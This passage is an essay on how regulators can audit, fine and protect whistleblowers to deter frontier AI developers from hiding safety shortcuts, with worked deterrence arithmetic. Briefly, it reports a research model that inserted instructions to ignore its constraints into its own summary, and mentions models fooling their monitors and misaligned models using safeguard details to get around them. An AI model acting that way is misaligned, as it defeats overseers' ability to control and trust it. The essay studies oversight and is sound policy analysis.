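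- whether the developer has deliberately tried to get its models to fool the software that monitors them

An auditor could use the company's logs to check what share of changes experts review, so this figure is much better evidence than a statement that humans "oversee" the models. However, a reviewer who approves everything without reading it would produce the same figure.

Charnock and colleagues also warn that if a developer reveals how much computing power it devotes to internal work, rivals may learn its strategy and speed up their own efforts. Details of safeguards could help attackers or a misaligned model get around those safeguards. They propose that developers publish summaries and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders, sometimes after a delay. Developers would report test scores after each major update to an internal model, or every 90 days if that came sooner.

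The paper is less convincing when it argues that developers ultimately benefit from revealing worrying practices because they can then fix them before they cause an incident. A developer can fix a fault without telling anyone. If it lets models work unsupervised for days to stay ahead of a rival, and a regulator would make it stop, it loses by disclosing the practice. It will probably disclose it only if the law requires it to and there is a real chance that someone would discover a false answer.

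### Employees who report

Outsiders found the wiki because the agents had written on public pages. Outsiders could not have found that way one of the cases that OpenAI published in September, in which a research model, when summarizing its own work, inserted instructions to ignore its normal constraints. When an incident stays inside a company, its discovery depends mainly on audits and employees.

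Suppose ten employees know about a concealed incident, and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 40%. If the penalty for concealment is $50 million, the company's expected penalty is $20 million, so a regulator can charge up to that amount for incidents the company reports itself without making concealment the less expensive choice. If better legal protection raises each employee's chance of reporting to 10%, the chance of discovery rises to 65% and the maximum charge to about $33 million. Whistleblower protection therefore makes companies more willing to report incidents, even if no employee ever uses it.

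A developer can respond by telling fewer people about an incident. If only three employees know, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of discovery falls to 14%. This is a reason to protect everyone who might come across an incident, including contractors and junior engineers. California's late amendments to SB 53 did the opposite, as Winshell (2025) explains in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

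Companies can also protect employees through their own policies. OpenAI has published one that prohibits retaliation against staff who raise concerns, including about AI safety. But according to Nolan, unnamed employees told Reuters that executives had pressed them to keep quiet about the wiki. The company denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. The employees went to journalists, who could publicise the episode but couldn't demand the logs.

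Some employees also have reason to stay silent because they took part in the misconduct. Angelucci and Han study whether the state should reduce penalties when employees report their company's misconduct, and note that such schemes are rare. Most leniency programmes reward the company for coming forward, and often protect its staff too. An engineer who shortened a test on a manager's orders may be the best witness to the developer's hidden safety effort, and will be more willing to speak if the law protects engineers who report before their employer does.

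Paying whistleblowers could also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases. Under SB 53, 30% of the maximum fine for one violation would be $300,000, which is not much to a researcher whose shares in the company may be worth millions.

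## How often to audit and how much to fine

A developer deciding whether to hide something has to guess the chance that anyone will find out. When discovery depends on employees and journalists, it is largely a matter of luck. A regulator that can order audits can set the chance of discovery and then work out how large a fine it needs to deter concealment.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose a regulator audits a developer with probability a. The audit condemns a developer that skimped on safety with probability d, the **detection rate**, and a careful one with probability f, the **false-alarm rate**. A condemned developer pays a fine F. A skimping developer therefore expects to pay a × d × F and a careful one a × f × F. Skimping stops being profitable when the difference is at least as large as the temptation T:

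a × (d − f) × F ≥ T

The developer with $3 billion could gain $10 million a year by skimping on safety. If the regulator audits it every year, and the audit catches skimping 60% of the time but wrongly faults careful work 10% of the time, the fine has to be at least $20 million. At that level, a skimping developer expects to pay $12 million a year and a careful one $2 million, so the $10 million difference offsets the gain from skimping. If the regulator audits only every other year on average, the fine has to be at least $40 million.

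False alarms raise the fine that the regulator needs, and they mean that careful developers get fined too. With a false-alarm rate of 40%, the fine would have to be $50 million, and a careful developer would pay an average of $20 million a year, which might drive it out of the state. If careful and careless developers failed audits equally often, no fine would give them a reason to be careful.

Both rates are probably poor in AI currently, because auditors have no agreed standard to apply. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) lists this lack among the main obstacles to regulating AI. The condition also assumes that auditors report what they find, which depends partly on who pays them.

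### What California's $1 million adds up to

The penalty section of SB 53, California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. With yearly audits of the quality just described, a $1 million fine would add $0.5 million to the expected cost of skimping, a twentieth of what a developer gains by skimping. California also doesn't have yearly audits. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped them, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025).

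Much therefore depends on how a court counts violations, which the section doesn't specify. The section covers failing to publish or send a compliant document, making a false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, and breaking one's own framework. A developer that promised four weeks of testing and did nine days has broken its framework. It may also have misdescribed the testing in its transparency report and in a summary for the state. Three maximum fines would add $1.5 million to the expected cost of skimping. A court would have to find 20 violations to reach $20 million, perhaps by counting every missing test separately. Under the FRONTIER Act's daily count, fines would reach that amount after 20 days.

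Damage to a developer's reputation adds to the penalty from the fine. If a developer that fails an audit loses $19 million of business, a $1 million fine is enough, provided audits are yearly. But customers' reactions depend on how common they think skimping is. A failed audit raises their estimate of the chance that this developer skimped from 50% to 86% if they believe half of all developers skimp, but only from 5% to 24% if they believe one in twenty does, because most failed audits are then false alarms. The reputational penalty therefore weakens as the rule makes skimping rarer, so a regulator can't rely on it alone.

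A court order delaying a model's release could deter skimping much more. The six-week delay in the earlier example cost a developer $30 million. If every failed audit led to such a delay, the expected cost of skimping would rise by $15 million, more than the whole temptation. However, the penalty section provides only for civil penalties. Courts can issue orders in whistleblowers' lawsuits, and those orders stay in force during an appeal, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. But an order protecting an employee would not normally delay a model. The attorney general might use California's general law against unfair business practices to seek an order that did, though it is hard to say how a court would respond.

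### Rare audits and enormous fines

Under the deterrence condition, it seems a regulator could save money by auditing very rarely and setting an enormous fine. The economist Gary Becker set out this logic for crime in general in 1968. With a fine of $2 billion, our regulator would need to audit only once in a hundred years on average. If an audit costs $2 million, the regulator's average yearly audit bill would fall from $2 million to $20,000.

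Limited liability is one obstacle, because the developer can pay at most $3 billion. With a temptation of $10 million, the regulator has to audit in at least 0.67% of years, or about once in 150 years. That is hardly a constraint, but $10 million is a small temptation for a company of this size. If a close race raised the temptation to $600 million, the regulator would have to audit in at least 40% of years. Above $1.5 billion, no fine the developer could pay would be enough, even with an audit every year.

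Honest errors are a more general problem. With the $2 billion fine, a careful developer has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of losing two thirds of its assets to a false alarm. The average loss is $2 million a year, the same as before, but risk-averse owners would much prefer the smaller, more frequent fine. Huge fines also remove any reason to stop at a small violation. A developer that faces a $2 billion fine for cutting testing from four weeks to three might as well cut it to nine days.

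Judges, juries and regulators may also refuse to impose a penalty that seems out of proportion. Suppose that courts demand stronger proof as the fine rises:

| Fine | Skimping developers condemned after an audit | Careful developers condemned after an audit | Difference in expected fines per audit | Audit rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 60% | 10% | $10 million | 100% |
| $200 million | 20% | 2% | $36 million | 28% |
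| $2 billion | 1% | 0% | $20 million | 50% |

In this invented example, raising the fine from $20 million to $200 million lets the regulator audit much less often. Raising it again to $2 billion means the regulator has to audit more often than before, because courts almost never impose a fine that large.

European privacy law gives some reason to expect such reluctance. The law allows very large fines, but *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that only 1.3% of investigations by data-protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. Authorities or courts later cut many of those fines substantially. The percentage is only suggestive, since many investigations may have concerned trivial complaints or companies that fixed the problem.

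### Auditing the reports worth faking

A regulator can save money more safely by making its audits depend on what developers report. The economist Robert Townsend introduced the basic model of **costly verification** in 1979. In it, an investor must pay to check how much a borrower's business has earned. All reports that the investor leaves unchecked must lead to the same repayment, because otherwise the borrower would always choose the report with the lowest one. The borrower therefore owes a fixed sum, and the investor checks the books only if the borrower reports that it can't pay. Ordinary debt works much like this, with bankruptcy as the check.

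Suppose a regulator delays the release of any model that its developer reports to be dangerous, and the delay costs the developer $30 million. No developer gains by exaggerating the danger, so the regulator can accept reports of high danger without checking. It needs to audit reports of low danger, because a developer could save $30 million by filing a false one. In Townsend's model the investor checks bad news instead of good news, again because that is the news someone would profit from inventing.

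Townsend concentrated on checks that happen either always or never, but Dilip Mookherjee and Ivan Png showed in 1989 that random checks are generally better. Suppose a developer that honestly reports high danger faces a delay costing it $30 million. If it falsely reports low danger, an audit always exposes the lie, and the developer then pays a $50 million fine on top of the cost of the delay, for a total of $80 million. Without an audit, the lie costs it nothing. The developer will be honest if the regulator audits at least three in eight reports of low danger, so auditing all of them would waste money.

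Mookherjee and Png also found that people whose audits confirm an honest report should get a reward. In the deterrence condition, a $20 million bonus for passing an audit has the same effect as a $20 million fine for failing one, so a bonus could help with developers too poor to pay a large fine. But with yearly audits and the original error rates, the state would pay an average of $18 million a year to a careful developer and $8 million to a skimping one. A faster review of the developer's next model might be a cheaper reward.

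In 1984, David Baron and David Besanko modeled the auditing of a monopoly that reports its costs to the regulator that sets its price. The regulator audits only when the reported cost is high, and fines the company if the audit finds a cost too low to fit the report. Since actual costs depend partly on luck, an honest company sometimes pays the fine.

An AI regulator could use a similar trigger. If four developers report that their models correctly answer 30% to 40% of a set of difficult virology questions, and a fifth with a comparable model reports 5%, the fifth is the obvious one to audit. Auditors could often tell from its test logs whether the developer had barely tried to get the answers out of the model.

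### When auditing isn't worth the regulator's while

In all three of these models, the regulator can promise in advance to audit and then keep its promise, but it may not want to. If the threat of audits makes every developer careful, audits cost money without catching any careless developers, and any developer that fails one was careful. A regulator that understood this would be tempted to skip the audits and forgive the fines.

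The **inspection game** shows what happens when the regulator can't bind itself. The developer decides whether to skimp, and the regulator decides whether to audit, without seeing the other's choice. The temptation is still $10 million. The fine is now $50 million, an audit catches skimping 80% of the time and never condemns a careful developer, and it costs the regulator $2 million. The regulator values each detection at $20 million. The table gives their average gains and losses compared with a careful developer and no audit, leaving out the harm that skimping does to the public:

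| | The regulator audits | The regulator doesn't audit |
|---|---|---|
| The developer is careful | Developer: zero; regulator: −$2 million | Both: zero |
| The developer skimps | Developer: −$30 million; regulator: +$14 million | Developer: +$10 million; regulator: zero |

No pair of fixed choices by the regulator and the developer is stable. If the regulator never audits, the developer skimps on safety, which makes auditing worth the cost. If the regulator always audits, the developer is careful, and the regulator then wants to stop auditing.

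In equilibrium, both the regulator and the developer have to be unpredictable. The regulator must audit just often enough to make the developer indifferent between skimping and not skimping. If a is the chance of an audit, a × 80% × $50 million must equal $10 million, so a is 25%. The developer must skimp just often enough to make the regulator indifferent between auditing and not auditing. If s is the chance that the developer skimps, s × 80% × $20 million must equal $2 million, so s is 12.5%. With eight similar developers, this could mean that one is skimping at any time.

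Suppose the legislature doubles the fine to $100 million. The regulator now needs to audit only 12.5% of the time, but the developer still skimps 12.5% of the time, because the larger fine doesn't change whether an audit is worth $2 million to the regulator. If developers skimped any less, the regulator would stop auditing. The political scientist George Tsebelis made this argument about crime in his 1990 paper "Penalty Has No Impact on Crime".

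To reduce skimping, the legislature has to change the regulator's incentives. If audits cost $1 million, or if the regulator valued each detection at $40 million, the rate of skimping would fall to 6.25%. If the regulator could keep the $50 million fine on top of the $20 million it already gets from a detection, the rate would fall to about 3.6%, and larger fines would reduce it further. But a regulator that keeps the fines would also gain from penalizing careful developers.

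### What a binding promise buys

Suppose the regulator can commit to auditing 26% of the time. Skimping would then cost the developer $10.4 million on average, slightly more than it would gain, so it never skimps. The regulator spends $520,000 a year on audits instead of $500,000.

In the running example, safety effort prevents $500 million of expected harm a year, so a developer that skimps 12.5% of the time causes an extra $62.5 million of expected harm a year. An additional $20,000 a year of auditing prevents all of it. The numbers are invented and the ratio of benefit to cost is implausibly high, but commitment would be valuable under much less favourable assumptions too.

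The state has to keep its promise even after several years of audits that find no violations. Legislators looking for savings may question spending half a million dollars a year on such audits, and if they cut the budget, skimping on safety becomes profitable for developers again. Developers could then alternate between complying and skimping for years.

Illinois avoids this by writing a yearly audit into law and making the developer hire the auditor, so no official can decide to skip it. The consequences of a bad audit are much less certain, because the state still has to decide whether to sue. Developers who know the timetable can also prepare for the audit. A state could add surprise audits and draw their dates in a public lottery, so that outsiders would notice if it stopped holding them.

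### Thresholds and overstretched auditors

One of two 2026 models of auditing, *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026), covers people who claim a benefit, such as welfare payments that depend on their savings. Each person knows their own type, here how much they have saved, and may report a false one. The principal, here the welfare agency, publicly commits in advance to how often it will audit each kind of report. Audits always expose a lie, and the penalty is at least as large as the payment. The population is large enough that no single person affects the totals. When several equilibria are possible, the model assumes the one that is worst for the principal.

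In an example from Das and colleagues, half the people are entitled to a payment of 1 and half to a payment of 2, and falsely claiming 2 brings a penalty of 4. Someone entitled to 1 gains by lying if the audit rate is below a quarter and loses if it is above. At exactly a quarter, people entitled to 1 are indifferent between lying and telling the truth, so in the worst case they all lie. The principal then gets 0.25 per person, compared with almost 1.875 at a rate just above a quarter. Das and colleagues prove that such games may have no best audit rate, because the principal can always do slightly better by moving closer to the threshold.

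Saving money by auditing at a rate just above the estimated threshold is risky, because the developer's behaviour changes abruptly at the true threshold. If our developer's temptation were $12 million instead of $10 million, the threshold would be 30%, and the developer would skimp every year under a regulator that had committed to 26%. Committing to 50% would cost $1 million a year and deter skimping for any temptation below $20 million. When audits are this cheap compared with the harm, a regulator unsure of the temptation should choose a rate well above its best estimate of the threshold.

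In the model, higher penalties or cheaper audits can only help the principal, which can audit less and keep the same deterrent. The apparent conflict with Tsebelis arises because a regulator that can commit to its audit rates can respond to a larger fine by spending less on audits without causing more lying. Das and colleagues also found that under fairly mild conditions, the principal gains nothing by waiting to see the overall pattern of reports before setting its audit rates.

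In the model, if a shortage of auditors means the principal can audit only a small enough share of people, then under any audit rule there is an equilibrium in which everyone claims the highest payment.

The same thing could happen with five AI developers. Suppose two have safe models and three have dangerous ones, a false report of low danger gains a developer $10 million, and the fine and detection rate are the same as in the inspection game. The regulator can audit one report of low danger a year. If two of the developers with dangerous models are honest, the third would face a one-in-three chance of an audit if it lied, because only three developers would be reporting low danger. Its expected fine would be $13.3 million, so it is honest too. But if all three lie, all five developers report low danger and each has only a 20% chance of an audit. The expected fine for lying is then $8 million,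 so lying is profitable. With two audits a year, the chance would be 40% even if all three lied, and the expected fine of $16 million would make lying unprofitable.

### Announcing the audits

Lin and colleagues model audits of data deletion under privacy law. A person can demand that a company delete their data, but an AI model trained on the data may still reflect it. Removing the data's influence, called machine unlearning, usually makes the AI model less accurate, so the company has a reason to do it badly. The company chooses how thoroughly to unlearn, and the auditor chooses how many tests to run. A company that fails any test pays a fine and has to unlearn the data properly.

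Write ε for how sloppy the deletion is, with zero meaning complete removal. Each test misses the violation with probability e^(−ε), so m tests catch it with probability 1 − e^(−mε). The auditor cares about both compliance and money, counting fines as income and tests as a cost. If it can't influence the company's choice, it adds tests only as long as they bring in more in fines than they cost. With a fine 20 times the cost of a test, their formula gives these results:

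| Sloppiness of the deletion, ε | Most profitable number of tests | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | zero |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 90% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 95% |

A fractional number of tests is an average over random audits. Testing isn't worthwhile when deletion is very good, and a few tests are enough to expose deletion that is very bad. As people make more deletion requests, thorough unlearning becomes more expensive, so the company deletes data less thoroughly. If fines are high and requests are numerous, the auditor can then test less and still catch more violations, because poor deletion is easier to detect.

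Lin and colleagues suggest this may help explain why China, which has heavier fines, has made required privacy audits less frequent while some European countries have made them more frequent. This comparison is weak evidence for the model because the two regions differ in many other ways.

Larger fines improve compliance here, unlike in the basic inspection game, partly because the auditor counts the fines as income. But in simulations, most of the improvement came before the fine reached about twice the cost of a test.

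In the model, an auditor always does better by its own standards if it commits to a number of tests and announces it in advance than if it keeps its plan secret. Compliance doesn't always improve, however. An auditor that cares enough about money will commit to fewer tests, tolerate sloppier deletion and collect more in fines after costs. Commitment therefore benefits the public only if the auditor has the right goals, so a legislature that wants careful developers should be wary of an AI regulator that has to fund itself from fines.

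Lin and colleagues report that announced audits raised the auditor's payoff by up to 2,549% and the company's by up to 75%, compared with a method that ignores how companies respond. These percentages mean little by themselves because they depend on which payoff the model counts as zero. The experiments used a small handwritten-digit classifier with 7,850 parameters, trained on 1,000 images.

Two assumptions would matter more for safety audits. The first is that the tests are independent, so each one gives the auditor another chance to find the fault. Ten tests for biological risks that all use similar prompts may all miss the same faults, in which case the last nine add little. The second, in the main analysis, is that there are no false alarms. If each test wrongly fails a compliant company 5% of the time, and one failure is enough for a fine, seven tests would result in fines for about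 30% of compliant companies.

### Random inspections in California and Gujarat

The effect of inspections is hard to measure because inspectors usually go where they expect trouble. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) warns that ordinary comparisons of inspected and uninspected workplaces can be highly inaccurate, even after researchers adjust for differences between them. For example, a workplace inspected after an unusually bad year would probably have fewer injuries the next year even without the inspection.

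California's workplace-safety regulator avoided this problem by choosing some of its inspections at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4% more at the inspected workplaces (95% confidence interval about 2% to 18%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (about 8% to 51%). The study found no evidence of harm to employment, sales, credit ratings or the firms' survival.

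This is good evidence that an inspection makes a workplace safer, though the wide intervals leave the size of the benefit uncertain. It doesn't directly test the deterrence condition, which is about the threat of an inspection. Both groups faced that threat, so the comparison leaves out any safety the threat had already produced. Some of the measured improvement may come from effects outside the theory, such as an inspector pointing out a hazard the employer hadn't noticed.

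An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat had a less encouraging result. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018) worked with the environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a group of industrial plants, and had it assign the extra visits at random. These plants complied only slightly more than plants inspected at the usual rate.

Duflo and colleagues attribute this to poor targeting, because the random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the ones the regulator chose. They then fitted a model of the regulator's behaviour to the experiment. In the model, half the plants get less than one inspection a year, while those the regulator expects to be dirtiest may get ten. Inspections the regulator targets reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That last figure is simulated, so it is less certain than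 the experimental result, but both suggest that a regulator's judgment can be worth a lot even when its information about pollution is poor.

The two experiments are compatible. The California study compared sites that got a random visit with sites that did not, whereas the Gujarat study added visits to a system that already concentrated on the worst polluters. The deterrence condition also implies that more inspections do little when penalties are small. With a $1 million fine and the error rates from the start of this section, a second audit each year would add only another $0.5 million to the expected cost of skimping.

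### Auditing a handful of companies

The regulators in these experiments had to choose which of many workplaces to visit. An AI regulator overseeing five frontier developers could audit all of them every year for $10 million, at $2 million per audit. It would still have to choose what to examine inside each company, and both random selection and the auditor's judgment are useful for that.

Suppose a developer ran 200 safety tests in a year and cut 40 of them short. An auditor that picks ten at random and reads the full logs has about a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 40. If the developer cut short only four, the chance falls to 19%, so random selection is much better at finding widespread skimping than a single important omission. To find a single omission, the auditor needs a lead, such as an employee's report, a recent near-miss or a danger score that seems too low. The auditor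 should therefore choose some tests at random, so that the developer can't treat any test as safe to neglect, and spend the rest of the audit on whatever looks suspicious.

How much a regulator should rely on its judgment in choosing whom to audit depends on how good that judgment is. The regulator in Gujarat could measure what came out of a plant and had years of experience with the industry. An AI regulator in its first years will have no comparable measurement and little experience, so it has reason to start with more random checks and shift towards targeted ones as it learns which of its suspicions are right.

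An AI regulator will also have more trouble finding out whether its audits work. Levine and colleagues needed 818 workplaces to detect a 9.4% change in injuries, which are far more common than AI catastrophes. No experiment on five companies could detect an effect of that size. The regulator could randomly choose which models get a deeper audit before release and later compare how many serious faults users found in each group, but with a few dozen models a year, a clear answer might take a long time.

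## Who audits, who pays and who checks the auditor

An audit deters skimping only if the auditor works hard and reports what it finds, and the regulator can't observe either. Suppose, as before, that a careful audit costs $2 million and fails 60% of developers that skimped and 10% of those that didn't. A cursory audit, in which the auditor reads only a few documents, costs $0.5 million and fails 10% of both groups, so it doesn't deter skimping. An auditor on a fixed fee keeps an extra $1.5 million by doing the cursory audit, and both kinds can end in the same clean report.

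An auditor may also find the problem and keep quiet, because the developer is its client.

### The price of silence

A developer could pay its auditor to hide evidence. The economist Jean Tirole modelled this danger in a 1986 paper on collusion in organisations. In his model, an owner employs a foreman to watch a worker. The foreman sometimes gets proof of how productive the worker is, which he can hide but not forge, and the worker can pay him to hide it. If the owner is a regulator, the foreman an auditor and the worker a developer, Tirole's result is that the regulator loses nothing by choosing a scheme that pays the auditor at least as much for handing over the evidence as the developer would pay to hide it.

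If a failed audit brings a $20 million fine, the developer would pay up to $20 million to pass. Bribery is a crime, so the developer is more likely to pay the auditor for consulting work. In 2000, the year before it collapsed, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. If the developer spends $20 million on consulting it doesn't need and the auditor makes a $4 million profit on it, a reward slightly above $4 million is enough to keep the auditor honest.

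This complicates any plan to rely on large fines. With a $2 billion fine, the auditor's silence is worth up to $2 billion to the developer, so the regulator has to raise the auditor's reward or penalty as well. Rewards also tempt auditors to fail careful developers. Tirole's foreman can't do this because he can't forge evidence, but an AI auditor deciding whether nine days of testing was "adequate" has much more discretion.

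In 1993, Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée modeled a firm with two auditors. The owner can routinely use a cheap auditor that may collude with the manager it examines, and send an honest but expensive one at random to check the first auditor's work. These random checks deter collusion without requiring the honest auditor to do most of the audits.

For an auditor that has found a violation, honesty pays when

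q × P ≥ B + S

where q is the chance that someone exposes a false pass, P is what the auditor then loses, B is the business it would lose by failing the client, and S is its profit from any favour the developer offers.

Suppose the auditor makes $0.5 million a year from a client it expects to keep for six more years, so B is $3 million, and the developer offers no favour. If a false pass has a 10% chance of exposure, the penalty must be at least $30 million to deter it. An auditor with only $6 million in assets can't pay that, so the chance of exposure would have to be at least 50%. If there were five frontier developers and failing one made all five avoid the auditor, B would be $15 million, and the auditor would pass the careless developer even if exposure were certain.

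### The audit experiment in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a remedy in Gujarat, the Indian state where they also studied random inspections. Industrial plants there had to submit pollution audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), they describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants. Roughly half kept the old system. For the rest, chosen at random, the researchers and the state regulator changed four things:

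1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central pool, instead of the plant, paid the auditor a fixed fee.
3. Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure called back-checking.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air. The back-checks found that 59% did. Many reported readings were just below the limit, which is hard to explain by careless measurement. The new system made auditors about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully at the plants in the new one, so the change came from their incentives rather than from replacing dishonest auditors.

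The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much plants typically differ from one another). The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the fall, probably because the regulator reserved its severe penalties for extreme violations.

The experiment doesn't show which of the four changes mattered, because the plants received them as a package. The accuracy bonus came a year after the rest, which provides weak evidence of its effect, but other things may also have changed that year. Random assignment and central payment remove B from the honesty condition, while back-checks raise q, so a legislature that adopted only one of them to save money might get much less than Gujarat did.

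A back-check also works best when someone can measure the same thing again. Technicians could return to a chimney within weeks to repeat a measurement. An AI regulator could rerun a safety test if the developer kept the exact version of the model that was tested, but a rerun would not show whether the first auditor had questioned the right engineers.

### Ratings that issuers paid for

Credit-rating agencies, which grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay, used to sell their ratings to investors. In the early 1970s they began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead. John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie compared ratings from Moody's with those from Standard & Poor's, which switched in 1974, a few years after Moody's. While only Moody's charged issuers, it rated the same bonds higher than Standard & Poor's did. The gap closed after Standard & Poor's switched, and its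 ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those expected to bring in larger fees.

In the best-known failure, Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the US commission that investigated the financial crisis. That figure alone doesn't prove that fees corrupted the ratings, because the agencies also used bad models and few people foresaw how far house prices would fall. The 1974 comparison is better evidence of how ratings depend on who pays, though the bonds it covered were much simpler.

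Competition among rating agencies didn't solve the problem. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the other two agencies' ratings rose and predicted default less well. Issuers choose which agency to hire, even though an agency's reputation with investors is supposed to keep it honest.

### Why paying only for catches fails

A regulator might instead pay auditors for every violation they find. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows how this can defeat its own purpose. In the paper's model, governments license private regulators to oversee AI companies that are racing one another to a valuable new capability. Each private regulator first chooses whether to invest in good detection. The companies observe that choice, then decide whether to develop safely. Skipping safety makes a company faster but risks a disaster, and a company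 caught doing so must slow down.

Suppose good detection costs a private regulator $1.5 million more than a superficial check and catches 60% of careless companies. The government pays the regulator $5 million for each one caught, a payment Bova and colleagues call a bounty incentive. If companies are careless, the investment in good detection earns an average of $3 million, twice its extra cost. But companies that see the investment become careful, so the regulator catches nobody and loses $1.5 million. It then stops investing, and the companies become careless again.

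A flat fee does no better, because a private regulator that does nothing collects it too. Under the proposed alternative, called vigilant incentives, private regulators receive a payment unless the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have caught. If the payment is $5 million, a private regulator that invests and deters carelessness keeps $3.5 million. One that doesn't invest faces careless companies and loses the payment whenever the government discovers what it missed.

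In this example, the government must discover a miss at least 30% of the time. At exactly 30%, the lazy private regulator earns $3.5 million on average, the same as a diligent one. If the government can discover only 10% of misses, the payment has to rise to $15 million. So the scheme still needs a government that can examine some developers itself, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge when they call for a vigilant public regulator.

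They also warn against very generous payments, except where the harm to outsiders is large enough to justify more caution, because such payments can encourage private regulators to slow companies down when the risk is low. In their model, private regulators with the right incentives balanced the two errors under uncertainty better than direct government regulation did. I would put less weight on that comparison than on the argument about bounties, which follows from simple arithmetic. The model has 50 companies and 50 private regulators that gradually copy whatever earns more, while frontier AI has only a handful of either.

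### Fixed checks or informed hunches

Someone therefore has to check the auditors, either according to a plan or when it suspects a problem. American accounting has tried both. Until 2002, accounting firms reviewed one another's audits. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after Enron's collapse, then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors of listed companies.

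*Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) models a simplified version of that choice. In the model, half of all projects are bad, and an auditor that works harder is more likely to spot a bad one. After a clean opinion, a checker decides how hard to verify it, and the auditor pays a penalty if the checker proves it wrong. Under the "judgment" system, which represents peer review, the checker gets a private clue about the project but can't commit to a level of verification in advance. Under the "commitment" system, which represents the PCAOB, the checker gets no clue but commits to a level of verification before the auditor starts work.

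Their formulas give the following results when a bad project loses $100 million and checking is moderately expensive. (The ratio of the auditor's penalty to its cost of effort is 0.8, and so is the ratio of the project's loss to the checker's cost of verification.)

| System | Chance the auditor spots a bad project | Chance the checker exposes a false pass | Average loss, including the cost of checking |
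|---|---|---|---|
| No auditor and no checker | zero | zero | $50 million |
| Judgment, with a worthless clue | 15% | 37% | $34.8 million |
| Commitment | 19% | 48% | $34.0 million |
| Judgment, with a perfect clue | 32% | 80% | $20.4 million |

Commitment beats uninformed judgment because the auditor works harder when it knows how much checking to expect. But a good clue helps far more, because the checker can focus on where the fault is and the auditor knows that it will. In this example, judgment becomes the better system once the clue is right about 62% of the time. Gao and colleagues prove that, in general, judgment is better if and only if the clue is informative enough. Commitment becomes relatively more attractive when verification costs more or when auditors respond more strongly to penalties.

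Redoing an AI audit takes skilled people weeks, which favours commitment. The quality of the clues could favour either arrangement. Peer review would probably work less well than the model predicts, because the model assumes a checker who cares only about investors, whereas real peer reviewers may go easy on a firm that will soon review them.

A public body could commit to rechecking a fixed share of AI audits at random and spend the rest of its budget on those that look suspicious. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Losing accreditation is a severe penalty for an auditor that does no other work, even one that couldn't pay a fine.

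### Four ways to employ a checker

Proposals for AI differ mainly in who chooses the checker and what it stands to lose.

| Proposal | Who chooses the checker | Who pays | What the checker loses by passing a careless developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing licensed verifiers | The developer | The developer | Its licence, if government finds out |
| Pooled fund | A public body, partly at random | All developers, through a levy | Future assignments and accuracy bonuses |
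| Insurer | The developer | The developer, through premiums | Its own capital, if there is a catastrophe |
| Public inspectorate | Government | Taxpayers or a levy | Little directly; officials may lose standing |

In 2019, Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets". Government would set the outcomes it wants and license competing private regulators, and every AI company would have to hire one. Dean Ball, a policy writer, has argued for a voluntary version that would protect participating developers from some lawsuits. Fathom, a nonprofit, promotes a similar approach using what it calls independent verification organisations (IVOs).

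The best argument for IVOs is that private bodies can pay AI specialists far more than a government can and have a commercial reason to invent better tests. A developer's lawyers also can't spend five years waiting for an IVO's methods to become outdated, as they might with a statute. The obvious objection is that developers will choose the most lenient verifier, as bond issuers seem to have done with rating agencies. Supporters reply that the government would revoke a lax verifier's licence. But the government would first have to recognise lax verification, and ten years without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence of whether a verifier was lax.

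Protection from lawsuits makes the bargain riskier. If a certificate removed all liability from our $3 billion developer, its temptation would rise from $10 million to $40 million, and the verifier would have to provide all the missing deterrence. Ball's supporters could fairly answer that liability wasn't enough to make this developer careful anyway, but liability might already deter a company as rich as Alphabet.

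The FRONTIER Act avoids part of the problem, because its IVOs would report directly to government, but the developer would still choose the IVO.

Under a pooled fund, developers pay a levy and a public body picks the auditor. With five frontier developers and yearly audits at $2.5 million each, the fund would need $12.5 million a year. An auditor would lose nothing by giving a developer a failing result, because the developer has no say in the auditor's next assignment. The evidence for this proposal, which comes from Gujarat, is stronger than the evidence for any rival proposal.

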